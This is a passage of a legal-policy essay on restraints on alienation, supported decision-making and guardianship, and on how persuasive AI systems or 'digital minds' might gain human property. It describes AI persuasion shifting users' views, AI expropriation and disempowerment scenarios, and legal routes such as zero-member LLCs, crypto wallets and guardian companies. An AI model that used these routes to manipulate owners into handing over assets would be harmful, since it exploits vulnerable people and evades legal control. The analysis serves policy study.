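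Shares in Alaska Native corporations are restricted in a similar way. In 1971 Congress settled Native land claims by transferring about 44 million acres and nearly $1 billion to corporations owned by Alaska Natives. Shareholders cannot sell or pledge their original shares, and creditors cannot seize them, though a court can transfer them in a divorce or child support case. Shareholders can also give them to certain relatives who are Native or descended from Natives. The corporations can still sell land, so the restriction protects each person's shares but not all of the company's property.

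The devices compare as follows.

| Device | Stops a gift? | Stops a sale? | Stops a creditor? | Stops a guardian? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spendthrift trust from someone else | Until the trustee pays | Until the trustee pays | Mostly, until the trustee pays | From selling the interest, not from collecting payments |
| Trust for oneself, ordinary rule | Not of her own interest | Not of her own interest | No | No |
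| Trust for oneself, asset-protection statute | Until the trustee pays | Until the trustee pays | Mostly, after a few years | From selling the interest, not from collecting payments |
| Texas or Florida homestead | Only if a spouse refuses | Only if a spouse refuses | Mostly | No, if a judge approves the sale |
| ERISA pension | Mostly, until the plan pays | Until the plan pays | Mostly, until the plan pays | Not from collecting payments |
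| Cooling-off right | No | Rarely | No | No |
| Māori freehold land | To outsiders, unless the owners and court agree | To outsiders, unless the owners and court agree | Mostly | The same limits apply |
| Alaska Native shares | Except to certain relatives | Yes | Mostly | The same limits apply |

None of these devices fully protects a ward from a bad guardian, because a guardian who collects her income can spend it on fees. But a trust set up by someone else keeps the principal with a trustee the family chose. If the widow's $300,000 had been in such a trust, her guardian would have had to ask the trustee for money beyond the regular payments, and a careful trustee might have questioned $30,000 a year in professional fees. A judge might also have decided that she didn't need a conservator, since the trustee was already managing most of her money.

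### What it costs to be bound

A restraint that keeps money from a persuader can also keep the owner from using it well. Suppose the widow needs $150,000 for treatment and her trust pays only $40,000 a year. If the trustee has no power to pay more, she goes without treatment while the fund remains intact. But if the trustee can pay more, a persuader can coach her to ask for the money.

Owners also lose access to credit, because a lender wants collateral it can sell. Texas banned most home-equity loans until voters amended its constitution in 1997. It still caps them at 80 percent of the home's value and requires a wait of at least twelve days before closing. Many owners of Māori land struggle to get mortgages, because a bank that took the land could not easily sell it to an outsider. Even someone with a sound plan may be unable to build a house on family land.

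A subtler drawback is that an owner's earlier wishes overrule her later ones. Suppose the widow binds herself at 65 never to give away her house, and at 80 wants to give it to the niece who has nursed her for five years. She knows more at 80 about who has been kind to her, but at 65 no neighbour was influencing her. Binding herself makes most sense for property she will need whatever happens, such as a home and a basic income, because she is less likely to have a good reason to give that away. Hirsch sets a similar limit on one public argument for spendthrift trusts, that they may keep beneficiaries off welfare. In Hirsch's view, this justifies protecting only as much income as welfare would provide.

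A persuader might also influence her before she binds herself. The neighbour could warn her, truthfully, that old people are often cheated, and suggest an irrevocable trust with himself as trustee. The trust would then make it harder for her to take the property back from him.

### Whom would a persuader approach?

Each of these devices leaves somebody with the power to release the property. That person is the owner in a homestead or an ordinary revocable trust, and often the trustee in a spendthrift trust. Amasa Eaton was one of his mother's three trustees, and was said to have received $25,000 from the fund after his bankruptcy. The Supreme Court held that he could keep whatever the trustees had chosen to pay him. A professional trustee who has never met the neighbour would be harder to persuade, but may follow advice from the same AI system as the widow does.

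Under the Uniform Trust Code, beneficiaries can also generally end a trust together if the person who set it up agrees. If that person is dead, they must convince a court that the trust no longer serves any important purpose. Greenleaf Trust notes that Michigan treats a spendthrift clause as such a purpose unless the trust says otherwise, while the Uniform Trust Code offers states the opposite presumption. Under the code's text in the New Mexico Legislature's *House Bill 111*, a trust's terms cannot remove a court's power to modify or end it.

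Group ownership protects people much better from an average persuader than from an exceptionally good one. Suppose twenty people own equal shares in a block of land, a sale needs the agreement of fifteen, and each decides independently. A persuader who succeeds with 20 percent of people has less than a one in a million chance of getting fifteen to agree. At 50 percent, the chance is about 2 percent. At 90 percent, it is about 99 percent, which is higher than the chance of persuading a single owner, and the few who refused would lose their land as well. Real relatives talk to each other, so a single cousin could sway the others for or against a sale. In New Zealand the persuader would also need the court's approval.

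A legislature can lift restrictions on selling property for all the owners they cover at once. The US government did this to many Native American landowners when it ended the trust on their allotments early. Under a 1967 law, New Zealand converted Māori land with four or fewer owners into ordinary land, often without the owners' consent, before later laws restored stronger protection. In 1987, by contrast, Congress extended the ban on selling Alaska Native shares, which was due to expire in 1991. The ban now lasts indefinitely unless a corporation's shareholders vote to end it. A digital mind that wanted those shares would therefore have to persuade either Congress or the holders of a majority of a corporation's votes.

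## Can supported decision-making replace guardianship?

Under supported decision-making, an owner gets help understanding her options, making up her mind and telling others what she has decided. Unlike a restraint on alienation, it leaves her free to do anything with her property. According to *Experiences and perceptions of everyday decision-making*, definitions vary, but under all of them she chooses the helper and makes the final decision. Many reformers want supported decision-making to replace guardianship, and several countries have changed their laws in that direction.

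### What Article 12 requires

The reformers' main legal argument comes from Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, a 2006 treaty that the United States has signed but not ratified. Under the article's second paragraph, disabled people enjoy legal capacity "on an equal basis with others in all aspects of life". Legal capacity means both holding rights and being able to act on them, so a ward who owns a house but cannot sell it holds a right without being able to act on it. The third paragraph requires governments to give disabled people access to any support they need to use that capacity.

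To guard against abuse, the fourth paragraph requires measures relating to legal capacity to respect the person's "rights, will and preferences" and be free of conflicts of interest and undue influence. They must also suit the person's circumstances, last for the shortest time possible and undergo regular independent review. The fifth paragraph covers property, including equal rights to inherit, borrow and control one's own finances.

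Lawyers disagree about whether the treaty bans guardianship. It says that measures should last for the shortest time possible, which sounds more like a restriction than help, so some governments conclude that it allows guardians as a last resort. Ireland entered a reservation to that effect when it ratified the treaty in 2018. In August 2026 it said it would keep the reservation and still allow others to decide for disabled people when "necessary", according to The Irish Times' *Ireland will retain substitute decision-making for disabled people when ‘necessary’, UN told* (2026).

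The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which monitors the treaty, disagrees with Ireland. Its *General comment No. 1 (2014)* calls for an end to guardianship and says that offering support alongside it is not enough. The Committee's interpretation carries weight but does not bind governments. The Committee rejects functional tests of capacity as well as tests based on a diagnosis or on unwise choices. It argues that officials apply functional tests only to disabled people, and that nobody can reliably assess the inner workings of another person's mind.

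On this view, a court could not take control of a healthy shareholder's property just because she could no longer follow the contracts behind her shares. She would keep her legal capacity however complicated the economy became. But the treaty promises support to disabled people, and she might not count as disabled.

The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities originally defined substitute decision-making by three features: a person loses legal capacity, someone else can appoint the decision-maker against the person's will, and the decision-maker follows the person's "best interests" instead of their wishes. Because "and" joined the three, a court-appointed representative who followed the person's wishes seemed to fall outside the definition. The Committee later issued a correction that changed "and" to "or". Any one feature is now enough, which rules out the system Ireland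 has adopted.

### People in crisis and people who cannot communicate

When serious efforts fail to establish what a person wants, the UN committee would have others act on the "best interpretation" of her will and preferences. Suppose the widow has a stroke and can no longer communicate. A guardian following her best interests might sell her house at a good price. Someone following the best interpretation would also consider that she had told her niece for twenty years that she wanted the house to stay in the family.

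Relatives are only moderately good at guessing what a patient would want. David Shalowitz and colleagues (2006) pooled 16 studies that asked relatives and other surrogates which medical treatment a patient would choose, and the surrogates were right 68 percent of the time.

Critics say that a "supporter" who decides for someone unable to communicate is a guardian under another name. Defenders reply that the supporter has to follow a different standard. Both seem right. The supporter does make the decision, but a rule that gives weight to a widow's known wishes makes it harder to justify selling her house just because the price is good.

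People in crisis are a harder problem, because they may express their wishes clearly. The UN committee insists on respect for a person's decisions even in a crisis, and on the right to take risks and make mistakes. Melvyn Freeman and colleagues (2015), writing in *The Lancet Psychiatry*, argued that the committee's approach could deprive people with severe mental illness of treatment they need and so undermine their other rights. Money raises a similar problem, for example if a man gives away $200,000 in one week of a manic episode and is horrified when he recovers.

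He could protect himself by leaving instructions while he is well. But the committee does not want such instructions to take effect because he has been found to lack mental capacity, so he would have to choose another trigger, such as his sister and his doctor agreeing that he has stopped sleeping. Advance instructions help only people who have had an episode before and planned for the next one.

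The psychiatrist George Szmukler (2019) gives a different answer by separating a person's "will" from their "preferences". The will is the person's deep and fairly stable values, while a preference may be only what they want this week. When the two conflict, he would generally give priority to the will. That would justify stopping the man's gifts. It might also help the widow if she had always meant her niece to have her house and suddenly offered it to a neighbour. But it would do little to protect her from an adviser who had gradually changed her values over ten years, because the gift would then match her will.

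Courts applying the new laws have also overruled people's clear wishes. Spain's reform took effect on 3 September 2021, and five days later its Supreme Court considered the case of a man who hoarded rubbish in his home and wanted no help. The judges ordered support anyway, reasoning that his disorder kept him from seeing that he needed it.

### How an agreement works in Texas

In 2015 Texas became the first American state to pass a law on supported decision-making agreements. Suppose the widow lives there, her memory has begun to fail, and she chooses her niece as her supporter. They sign an agreement in front of a notary or two witnesses, and no judge has to approve it.

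The agreement lists the kinds of decision the niece may help with. She can collect bank statements and medical records if she has any consent that privacy law requires. She can also explain the choices to her aunt and pass on her aunt's decision. She cannot decide for her aunt, and the agreement gives her no power to withdraw money. She must act loyally and avoid conflicts of interest. Either of them can end the agreement.

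A bank that receives a copy of the agreement must rely on it, and the law protects the bank if it does so in good faith. Staff should let the niece help, but they don't have to make a withdrawal that she requests on her own. Anyone who knows about the agreement and has reason to believe that the niece is exploiting her aunt must report it to the state.

The agreement does not oblige the widow to consult her niece. If the neighbour brings a deed while the niece is away, the widow can sign it. Colombian law is stricter, because someone with a support agreement must use the support for the transactions it covers, and a court can set aside a transaction made without that support. A Colombian agreement can therefore work like a restraint the owner places on herself, though for no more than five years at a time.

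### How far four countries have gone

Colombia, Peru, Spain and Ireland have changed their guardianship laws more than Texas has, but all four still let a court authorize someone to act for another person in some cases.

| Place | Reform | What happened to guardianship | If the person cannot express wishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombia | 2019 | Abolished for disabled adults | A judge can assign a supporter |
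| Peru | 2018 | Abolished for disability, kept for some other grounds | A judge can appoint a supporter |
| Spain | 2021 | Replaced by court-ordered support | A court can let the supporter act for the person |
| Ireland | 2015, in force 2023 | Courts are reviewing and discharging adult wards | A court can appoint a representative |
| Texas | 2015 | Kept alongside support agreements | A court can appoint a guardian |

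Peru's exceptions could affect people who lose money through persuasion or bad bargains. Its Civil Code still allows guardianship for people who have a spouse or heirs with a protected share, if they are spendthrifts or have lost more than half their property through mismanagement. A landowner who has children and sold her best plots to better-informed buyers might come under this rule even if she has no disability.

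Colombia has a useful safeguard against the wrong supporter. Before anyone signs a support agreement at a notary's office, the notary must interview the person being supported alone to check that the agreement reflects their wishes. This prevents a neighbour from answering for a widow, though he could still get past the interview by coaching her beforehand.

Ireland's figures suggest that few people use the lighter forms of support. An Irish decision-making assistance agreement resembles the Texan kind. Echo Live's *What is assisted decision-making?* explains that the person chooses which decisions it covers. A co-decision-making agreement goes further, because the person and a co-decision-maker decide jointly. The co-decision-maker must generally follow the person's wishes unless serious harm is foreseeable. If the person cannot make decisions even with this help, a court can appoint a decision-making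 representative.

By December 2023, eight months after the law took effect, Ireland had registered 7 assistance agreements, 8 co-decision-making agreements and 67 court-ordered representations, according to the Irish parliament (Oireachtas, 2023). Government of Ireland's *Minister Foley and Minister of State Naughton welcome the 2024 Annual Report* records another 705 representation orders in 2024. Government of Ireland's *Minister of State Higgins welcomes Independent Report* gives later totals of over 2,000 orders and more than 5,000 enduring powers of attorney, which people sign in case they lose capacity, but gives no number for either kind of support agreement.

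The new law has so far produced far more court-appointed representatives than registered supporters. That doesn't mean support has failed. Many of the court orders concern people leaving the old wardship system, who tend to have severe disabilities, and a family that helps informally may see no reason to sign anything.

The Mental Health Commission, which runs Ireland's Decision Support Service, commissioned the independent review behind that announcement. The review found that the service's director was effective and that her legal functions were working well. A broader review of the law, due by 2028, is meant to focus on the experience of people who use it.

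Closing the wardship system has taken longer than planned. The courts were supposed to review every adult ward by April 2026, but an amendment passed that March lets judges extend individual cases until 25 October 2027 at the latest, according to Mondaq's *Assisted Decision-Making* (2026). The National Advocacy Service's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) reports that independent advocates had helped 49 wards through the process by the end of 2025.

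A recent case shows that a court can follow the new procedure and still overlook what the person wants. Irish Legal News' *Supreme Court* describes Ava, a woman born in 1996 who has schizophrenia, autism and a learning disability. In 2026 the High Court discharged her from wardship and put her welfare and property under a representative from an official panel. Her half-sister appealed, saying that Ava wanted her father and that her lawyer was also acting for the official who had managed her affairs. The Supreme Court held that the High Court had misapplied the law and ordered a new hearing, but Ms Justice Hyland found no inherent defect in having representatives.

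### Does support improve people's lives?

The best controlled trials concern psychiatric treatment, where patients write down in advance what they want to happen in a crisis. The UN committee counts such planning as a form of support. Aurélie Tinland and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 394 French patients either to get help writing a plan from someone who had been mentally ill or to receive usual care. Over the next year, 27 percent of those offered help were compulsorily admitted to hospital, compared with 40 percent of those receiving usual care. An English trial of 569 patients, by Graham Thornicroft and colleagues (2013), found almost no difference, with 18 percent admitted in the planning group and 20 percent in the comparison group. In that trial, the patients' own clinical teams joined the planning meetings but did not always take them seriously.

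*Supported Decision‐Making Interventions in Mental Healthcare* (Francis, Hazelton and Wilson, 2024) reviews research on outcomes for people with mental ill health, but it too is about treatment planning. Support that helps a patient get the treatment she asked for may not help her resist a persuasive neighbour.

Studies of broader support agreements are much smaller. In a Massachusetts pilot, nine adults with intellectual or developmental disabilities used supporters they chose themselves. The Human Services Research Institute, which evaluated the pilot, reported no abuse and said the participants had become more confident. The pilot had no control group, and nine people are too few to show that abuse is rare. Even if a quarter of all supporters stole from the people they helped, a random group of nine would contain no victims about one time in thirteen. People who volunteer for a pilot probably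 also have more trustworthy helpers than average.

### When the helper shapes the choice

A supporter decides which options to mention first, which risks to explain and when to stop. A niece acting as supporter could steer her aunt without meaning to, and nobody else would be in the room.

The clearest evidence that helpers can do this unknowingly comes from facilitated communication, in which someone who cannot speak types while a helper steadies their hand. In 1993 Douglas Wheeler and colleagues showed pictures to twelve autistic people and their facilitators. Nobody typed the right word unless the facilitator had seen the same picture, and when the two saw different pictures, the typed word sometimes named the facilitator's. The facilitators had believed that the words came from the other person. Most supporters help people who can speak for themselves, so their influence is usually weaker.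 But the UN committee wants support to be available even to people whose communication very few others understand, and for them an outsider may be unable to check who is deciding.

The committee's account of undue influence would miss much of this, because it relies on signs of fear, aggression, threats, deception or manipulation. English courts would be more suspicious of a large gift to a supporter, since they can presume undue influence from a relationship of trust alone.

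Supervision is also lighter for supporters with the least formal powers. According to a presentation by Ireland's health service, HSE (2024), the Decision Support Service only receives notice of assistance agreements, whereas it reviews co-decision-making agreements before registering them and then checks reports and accounts. It can also send visitors. The committee wants outsiders to be able to challenge any supporter, but they can only do this if they know what is going on. An isolated widow might well choose the neighbour as her supporter because he is the only person she sees.

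Guardianship and support create different opportunities for theft. A guardian can empty an account on her own authority, while a supporter normally has to get the owner to sign or pay, and the owner can dismiss the supporter without going to court. But a guardian can also block a gift to a neighbour, which a supporter usually cannot do. The available abuse figures are too weak to settle which risk is larger, because Florida hardly checked its professional guardians and the Massachusetts figures cover only nine people, too few to estimate a rate.

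Fees weigh against guardianship in this comparison. Suppose 100 widows with $300,000 each have professional guardians, and each pays the $30,000 a year in guardian's and lawyers' fees from the earlier example, for a total of $3 million a year. Unpaid supporters would have to take everything from ten of the 100 widows each year to cause the same loss. The gap would shrink if the widows had to pay someone to do their accounts, or if unpaid relatives served as guardians. Even so, support looks like the better starting point for someone who can still say what she wants and has a decent relative. Guardianship is easier to defend for someone who keeps paying a persuader despite her supporter's advice.

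### Could an AI system be the supporter?

An AI system could support people who have nobody suitable to help them. It could read a 200-page contract and explain it in ordinary words, at any hour and for very little money. The UN committee says support should cost disabled people little or nothing and that governments must help those who are isolated. Support from an AI system could also be an owner's best defence against a guardianship petition under the American model act.

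Texas and Ireland both require a legally recognised supporter to be an adult, so for now an AI system would be a tool that the widow or her niece uses. It would not owe the widow a supporter's duties.

An AI that helps a person make decisions could still become the main influence on her. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had an AI writing assistant set up to favour one side. Their texts moved towards that side, and so did the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. The assistant only suggested how to continue their sentences, which is close to what a supporter does when helping someone to express a decision.

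Brian Earp and colleagues (2024) propose training a language model on a patient's own writings to predict which treatment she would want when she can no longer say. A similar model could offer a "best interpretation" of her wishes about property, and it might do better than relatives who are right two thirds of the time. But if she had relied on an AI adviser for the previous ten years, her emails would partly reflect its advice, and a model trained on them could present that influence as her own will.

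A regulator could measure the influence of AI supporters, which would give them one advantage over human supporters such as nieces. Suppose 2,000 owners, each deciding whether to sell some land, agree to be randomly assigned one of two AI systems to help them. If 60 percent of those using the first system sell and 20 percent of those using the second do, the systems are determining many of the decisions, even if every owner sincerely says that the choice was hers. The test would not show which system served its users better. It would also miss any influence that the two systems shared, so the regulator would need to include a group with human supporters.

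## Would digital minds use these routes, and could they lawfully do so?

An AI adviser with great influence over an owner threatens her property only if it, or whoever controls it, wants what she owns. Guive Assadi, who works for the AI company Mechanize, expects future AIs to want property but thinks they could have good reasons not to seize it. Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* gives the example of an AI that cares only about paperclips. It might like to own the whole world, but a revolt could fail, so it may get more paperclips by working, investing and buying them.

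Such an AI should prefer gifts even to purchases, since it can get a gift just by talking to someone. The reasons to expect AIs to avoid theft may therefore also be reasons to expect them to turn to persuasion.

### Who would be next?

Assadi asks why the other 49 American states don't take Alaska's property, which is worth roughly $1 trillion. They could amend the Constitution to do it and would easily win a war. He thinks the main reason is that everybody else would wonder whose turn came next, and people who expect to lose what they own stop working and investing. His historical example is Soviet Russia between 1918 and 1921, where he says industrial output fell by 80 percent after the government confiscated most land and factories. (A civil war was going on at the same time.)

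Suppose there are strong AIs, weak AIs and humans, and the humans no longer do any useful work. If the strong AIs took the humans' property, the weak AIs would fear that they were next. Filan, who interviewed Assadi, objected that the weak AIs still produce something, so the strong ones could take property only from those who produce nothing. Assadi replied that the weak AIs will be obsolete one day too. By then they will have savings, and they would not want a rule that lets others take property from the unproductive.

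This reply assumes that AI keeps improving. Filan therefore imagined AIs that never become obsolete and do 60 percent of all work. Assadi thought the AIs doing the other 40 percent might go on strike if humans lost their property. Filan pointed out that the strongest AIs could seize the weaker ones' computers and run more copies of themselves. Assadi answered that the weaker ones might destroy the computers first.

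Filan's best counterexample is the way humans treat pigs. If fear of precedent were a strong motive, people who expect superhuman AI would stop killing weaker creatures, to set a good example. Yet by Filan's estimate, most people who work on AI risk are not vegetarians. Assadi replied that most humans have never thought about the comparison, and that animals don't respect anyone else's rights either. The second point has some force, because human owners, unlike animals, could follow the rules that protect them. But the example suggests that a distant risk of being treated the same way does little to restrain someone who gains now.

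Assadi accepts that his argument fails if one AI, or a tightly coordinated group, quickly outgrows the rest of the economy and needs nobody else. He puts the chance of a disaster such as human extinction at around 5 to 10 percent if AIs get property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't.

### Jefferson's bargain

People can lose land without having all of it seized, as Assadi's own example from American history illustrates. Thomas Jefferson wanted American Indians to give up hunting for modern farming, which would leave them needing perhaps a tenth of their land. The United States would offer ploughs and training in exchange for most of the rest, and would recognise the borders of what they kept. Assadi contrasts this with Andrew Jackson's policy of driving the Cherokees and other tribes off their land despite treaties. He considers Jackson's policy irrational as well as wrong, because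 it gave other tribes less reason to trust American offers.

Assadi described Jefferson's plan to Filan as a "semi-coerced sale". Filan said this was still expropriation to some degree. Assadi agreed, and said the plan was economically rational, though he was not calling it just.

That concession matters for human owners because fear of precedent might stop AIs from taking everything, but it would not stop them from pressing humans to sell 90 percent of what they own. Jefferson also described a way to produce willing sellers in an 1803 letter to William Henry Harrison, the governor of Indiana Territory. He wrote that he would be glad to see influential Indians run up debts at government trading posts, because they would then "lop them off by a cession of lands".

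A government that can choose whom to negotiate with can present a seizure as a sale. Even Andrew Jackson's government wanted a signed treaty for the Cherokees' land. In 1835 it obtained one, for $5 million, from a small group of Cherokees who had no authority from their nation's government. Thousands of Cherokees signed petitions against the treaty, but the Senate ratified it by one vote.

### When humans have nothing left to sell

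Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, also favour property rights for AIs, but they expect trade to prevent conflict. They begin with a game in which each side chooses whether to attack the other. Each gets a payoff of 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, so both attack.

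Trade changes this result because it can go on indefinitely. If every exchange is worth 3 to each side, both have gained more than 5,000 after 1,667 exchanges, and attacking is no longer the better choice. But if humans run out of things to sell after 1,000 exchanges, trade is worth only 3,000 to the AIs, and an AI that foresaw this would do better to attack at the start.

Salib and Goldstein recognise that buying human resources gives AIs a reason for peace only until they have bought the ones they want. After that, the reason lasts only if human labour is worth something to AIs. Salib and Goldstein think it might be, even if AIs are better at every job. An AI whose goal is to discover prime numbers and which is short of computer chips could hire people to look after its servers, so that it can use all its chips for mathematics. Copying itself would not fix the shortage, because the copies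 need chips too. If the AI is short of energy instead, humans compete with it for what it needs most, and the argument fails. Even when the argument holds, the wage might be too low to live on.

If digital minds persuaded people to give away their assets, humans would run out of things to sell sooner. A digital mind that receives a house as a gift does not have to offer anything for it. In this model, persuasion therefore endangers even owners who resist it, because it reduces what humans as a group have to trade.

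Giving AIs property would help victims of persuasion, because a court could then order an AI to return a house or pay damages. Salib and Goldstein argue that fines cannot deter an AI with nothing to lose.

### Changing what owners want

Trade benefits both sides only if each knows what it wants. Jan Kulveit, lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, argued in February 2026 that economists who model a world with advanced AI are wrong to treat human preferences as fairly stable. He compares humans dealing with far more capable minds to a five-year-old dealing with her parents. Parents sometimes change a child's wishes through pressure or manipulation, but often they just point out a consequence or let her try something new.

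The comparison probably exaggerates how easily adults change. A small child depends on her parents for everything and has few settled values. Among adults, most of the effect of a single AI conversation on their opinions faded within months. But a digital adviser might have years to influence an owner, as parents do with a child.

Kulveit suggests that the law may have to shield human minds from some kinds of influence, though he isn't sure this would work. The law already lets children cancel most contracts, so courts don't have to decide whether an adult changed a child's wishes. A similar rule could let any adult cancel a large transfer to a much more capable mind within, say, two years, without having to prove undue influence. This would hurt honest sales, because a buyer would pay less for a house they might have to return. Adults would also be conceding that they are incompetent relative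 to digital minds, which could be used against them if someone later petitioned for a guardian.

### Does fear of precedent cover gifts and guardians?

Assadi and Filan discuss neither persuasion nor guardianship, so any answer to this question is an inference from their argument. A seizure frightens other owners because they had no way to prevent it, whereas a gift frightens hardly anyone. If the widow signs her house over to a digital mind, her neighbours can tell themselves that they would have refused, and they go on working and investing as before.

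Guardianship may alarm other property owners even less, because it gives them a reason to think they are safe. When Oklahoma judges put Osage oil income under white guardians, investors elsewhere did not lose faith in American property rights, since they did not expect a court to do the same to them. Weak AIs might react similarly if courts took control of human property because humans could supposedly no longer manage it. Filan's objection is stronger here than it was for seizure, because the law already distinguishes people who can manage property from those who cannot, so the strong AIs would not need to invent a dividing line.

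Weak AIs would still have some reason to worry, because a mind that can talk humans out of their savings might also talk weaker AIs out of theirs, and an economy too complicated for humans today could be too complicated for those AIs in ten years.

Suppose a weak AI owns assets worth 100 and could gain another 10 from humans if the rules on persuasion were lax. If lax rules also give it a 5 percent chance of losing everything to a stronger AI, its expected loss is 5, less than the gain, so it should prefer lax rules. At 20 percent, the expected loss is 20, and it should support strict rules, such as long cooling-off periods or a standard of competence that doesn't rise with the economy's complexity.

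A weak AI might also try to get protection only for itself, for instance through a competence test that weak AIs pass and humans fail. Human owners would be safer if the same rules protected them and weak AIs. Weak AIs might have little influence over those rules anyway, because they might not have political rights, a question Salib and Goldstein leave open.

### Can an AI system own a house today?

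AI systems are currently property. Salib and Goldstein point out that an AI cannot make an enforceable contract and that its owner can take whatever it earns. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court ruled that an AI system could not be the author of a copyrighted picture, partly because a copyright belongs first to its author and a machine cannot own property.

If the widow signed a deed naming an AI system as the new owner, the deed would probably be void and she would still own the house, because a deed needs a recipient who can hold title.

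Money is less safe. A bank account belongs to the person or company named on it, even if software decides every payment, but software can control a cryptocurrency wallet without a bank. If the widow sent Bitcoin to such a wallet, she might have a good legal claim to the coins but no practical way to recover them.

Several states have passed laws against legal personhood for AI. Idaho barred it in 2022, as Fox News notes. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and Utah forbade government bodies in 2024 to recognise personhood in AI, animals, plants or lakes.

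Newer bills are more detailed. Ohio's House Bill 469 would declare AI systems nonsentient and prevent them from being recognised as a person, a spouse, or an officer, director or manager, according to an Ohio Legislative Service Commission analysis. The Daily Dot's *Proposed Ohio law would block AI from doing this one very human* reports that the bill would also stop them from owning property or acting as legal proxies. The bill had its first hearing in October 2025 and was still in a House committee in April 2026, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469*. A 2026 bill in the Missouri House of Representatives would bar any AI from being an "owner, controller, or holder of title" of any property, including land and financial accounts.

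These measures mostly restate existing law, but they would stop judges from gradually changing it. They would also block the proposals of Assadi and of Salib and Goldstein. If those writers are right, barring AIs from owning anything makes it harder for them to receive gifts but gives capable AIs less reason to respect human property.

### Companies without human members

An AI system might get most of the benefits of ownership through a company. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, described how in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014). A person sets up a limited liability company and writes an operating agreement that commits the company to act on the AI's decisions. The person puts assets into the company and then resigns as its only member. The company can still own land and make contracts, but no human owns or directs it.

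However, many state laws dissolve a company after about 90 days without a member. Bayern argued that in some states the operating agreement can override this rule. He also suggested that two companies could own each other, so that neither lacked a member. In *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018), the lawyer Matthew Scherer disputed Bayern's reading of the statutes. No court seems to have decided the question.

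Such a company would also have trouble opening an American bank account, because banks normally have to identify at least one individual who controls a company first. A ban on AI personhood might not help the bank or the widow, because the company is the legal person and the AI has no official post. Missouri's word "controller" comes closer to covering Bayern's arrangement than Ohio's list of job titles does.

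In a simpler arrangement, one human stays on as a member and does whatever the AI advises. The company's public records would show nothing unusual.

### Trustees and guardians

An AI system cannot be a trustee, because a trustee has to be able to hold title and answer in court for mistakes. A human trustee or a licensed trust company can use AI to choose investments, but remains responsible for the result. The widow could not make an AI system the beneficiary of an ordinary trust either. She might be able to set up a trust to keep an AI system running, because the Uniform Trust Code allows some trusts without a human beneficiary, generally for up to 21 years. A court could reduce the fund if it held more than that purpose required.

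Guardians don't have to be human. The American model act lets a court appoint an organisation, such as the Guardianship Program of Dade County. In England, a trust corporation can manage the property of someone who lacks capacity, though only an individual can make decisions about that person's welfare. A company could therefore become the widow's guardian and leave most daily decisions to an AI system.

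The owner might choose the company herself. Under the model act, a judge choosing a conservator gives high priority to the person or organisation that the owner has nominated, for example in a power of attorney. A persuader that expected her memory to fail could suggest, years in advance, that she nominate a company friendly to it. The judge can appoint someone else but needs a reason.

Rules for professional guardians are written for human workers. Florida requires credit and criminal background checks for employees who have fiduciary responsibility for a ward. Those checks would reveal nothing about an AI system, which has no credit history or criminal record.

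### People who use persuasive AI and keep the proceeds

The most immediate danger requires no change in the law. A person or company can use an AI system to persuade owners to transfer their assets, then take title themselves. Nearly every American state has adopted a model act under which software can make a contract for whoever uses it, even if no human reviews the deal.

In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen gave $50,000 in Bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot he had talked to on social media. A chatbot cannot legally own Bitcoin, so people have to hold its money, and Truth Terminal's creator, Andy Ayrey, has planned a non-profit organisation for that purpose. The gift is not evidence that AI can take people's savings, because Andreessen knew that Truth Terminal was an AI, could easily afford the gift and called it a research grant.

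Suppose a company sells an AI companion, and the widow gives the company her house after talking to the AI every day for two years. The company gets a valid title, but her estate can sue for undue influence. The estate may have better evidence than it would against the neighbour, because the company's servers probably hold every conversation. The company could reply that nobody there told the AI to ask for the house. That defence might fail, because English courts have held since the eighteenth century that an innocent recipient cannot keep a gift that someone else obtained by undue influence. A court would still have to decide whether software can exert undue influence.

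Small gifts would be much harder to recover. If 100,000 users each gave the company an extra $2,000 a year, it would collect $200 million a year, and hardly any user would have lost enough to justify hiring a lawyer.

According to Meeker's *Fiscal Note & Local Impact Statement*, Ohio's bill would require developers, manufacturers and owners of AI systems to prioritize safety mechanisms against direct harm to people or property. The bill also defines when a parent company, manufacturer or developer may be liable. A gift that the widow made willingly might not count as direct harm.

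In all these cases the money goes from one group of humans to another, mainly the shareholders of companies with persuasive AI. It would pass out of human control if those companies came to follow their AI systems' advice on every important decision. Human directors would still vote on each decision, and a law against AI ownership would be hard to enforce against them because each director could truthfully say that she had read the advice and agreed with it.
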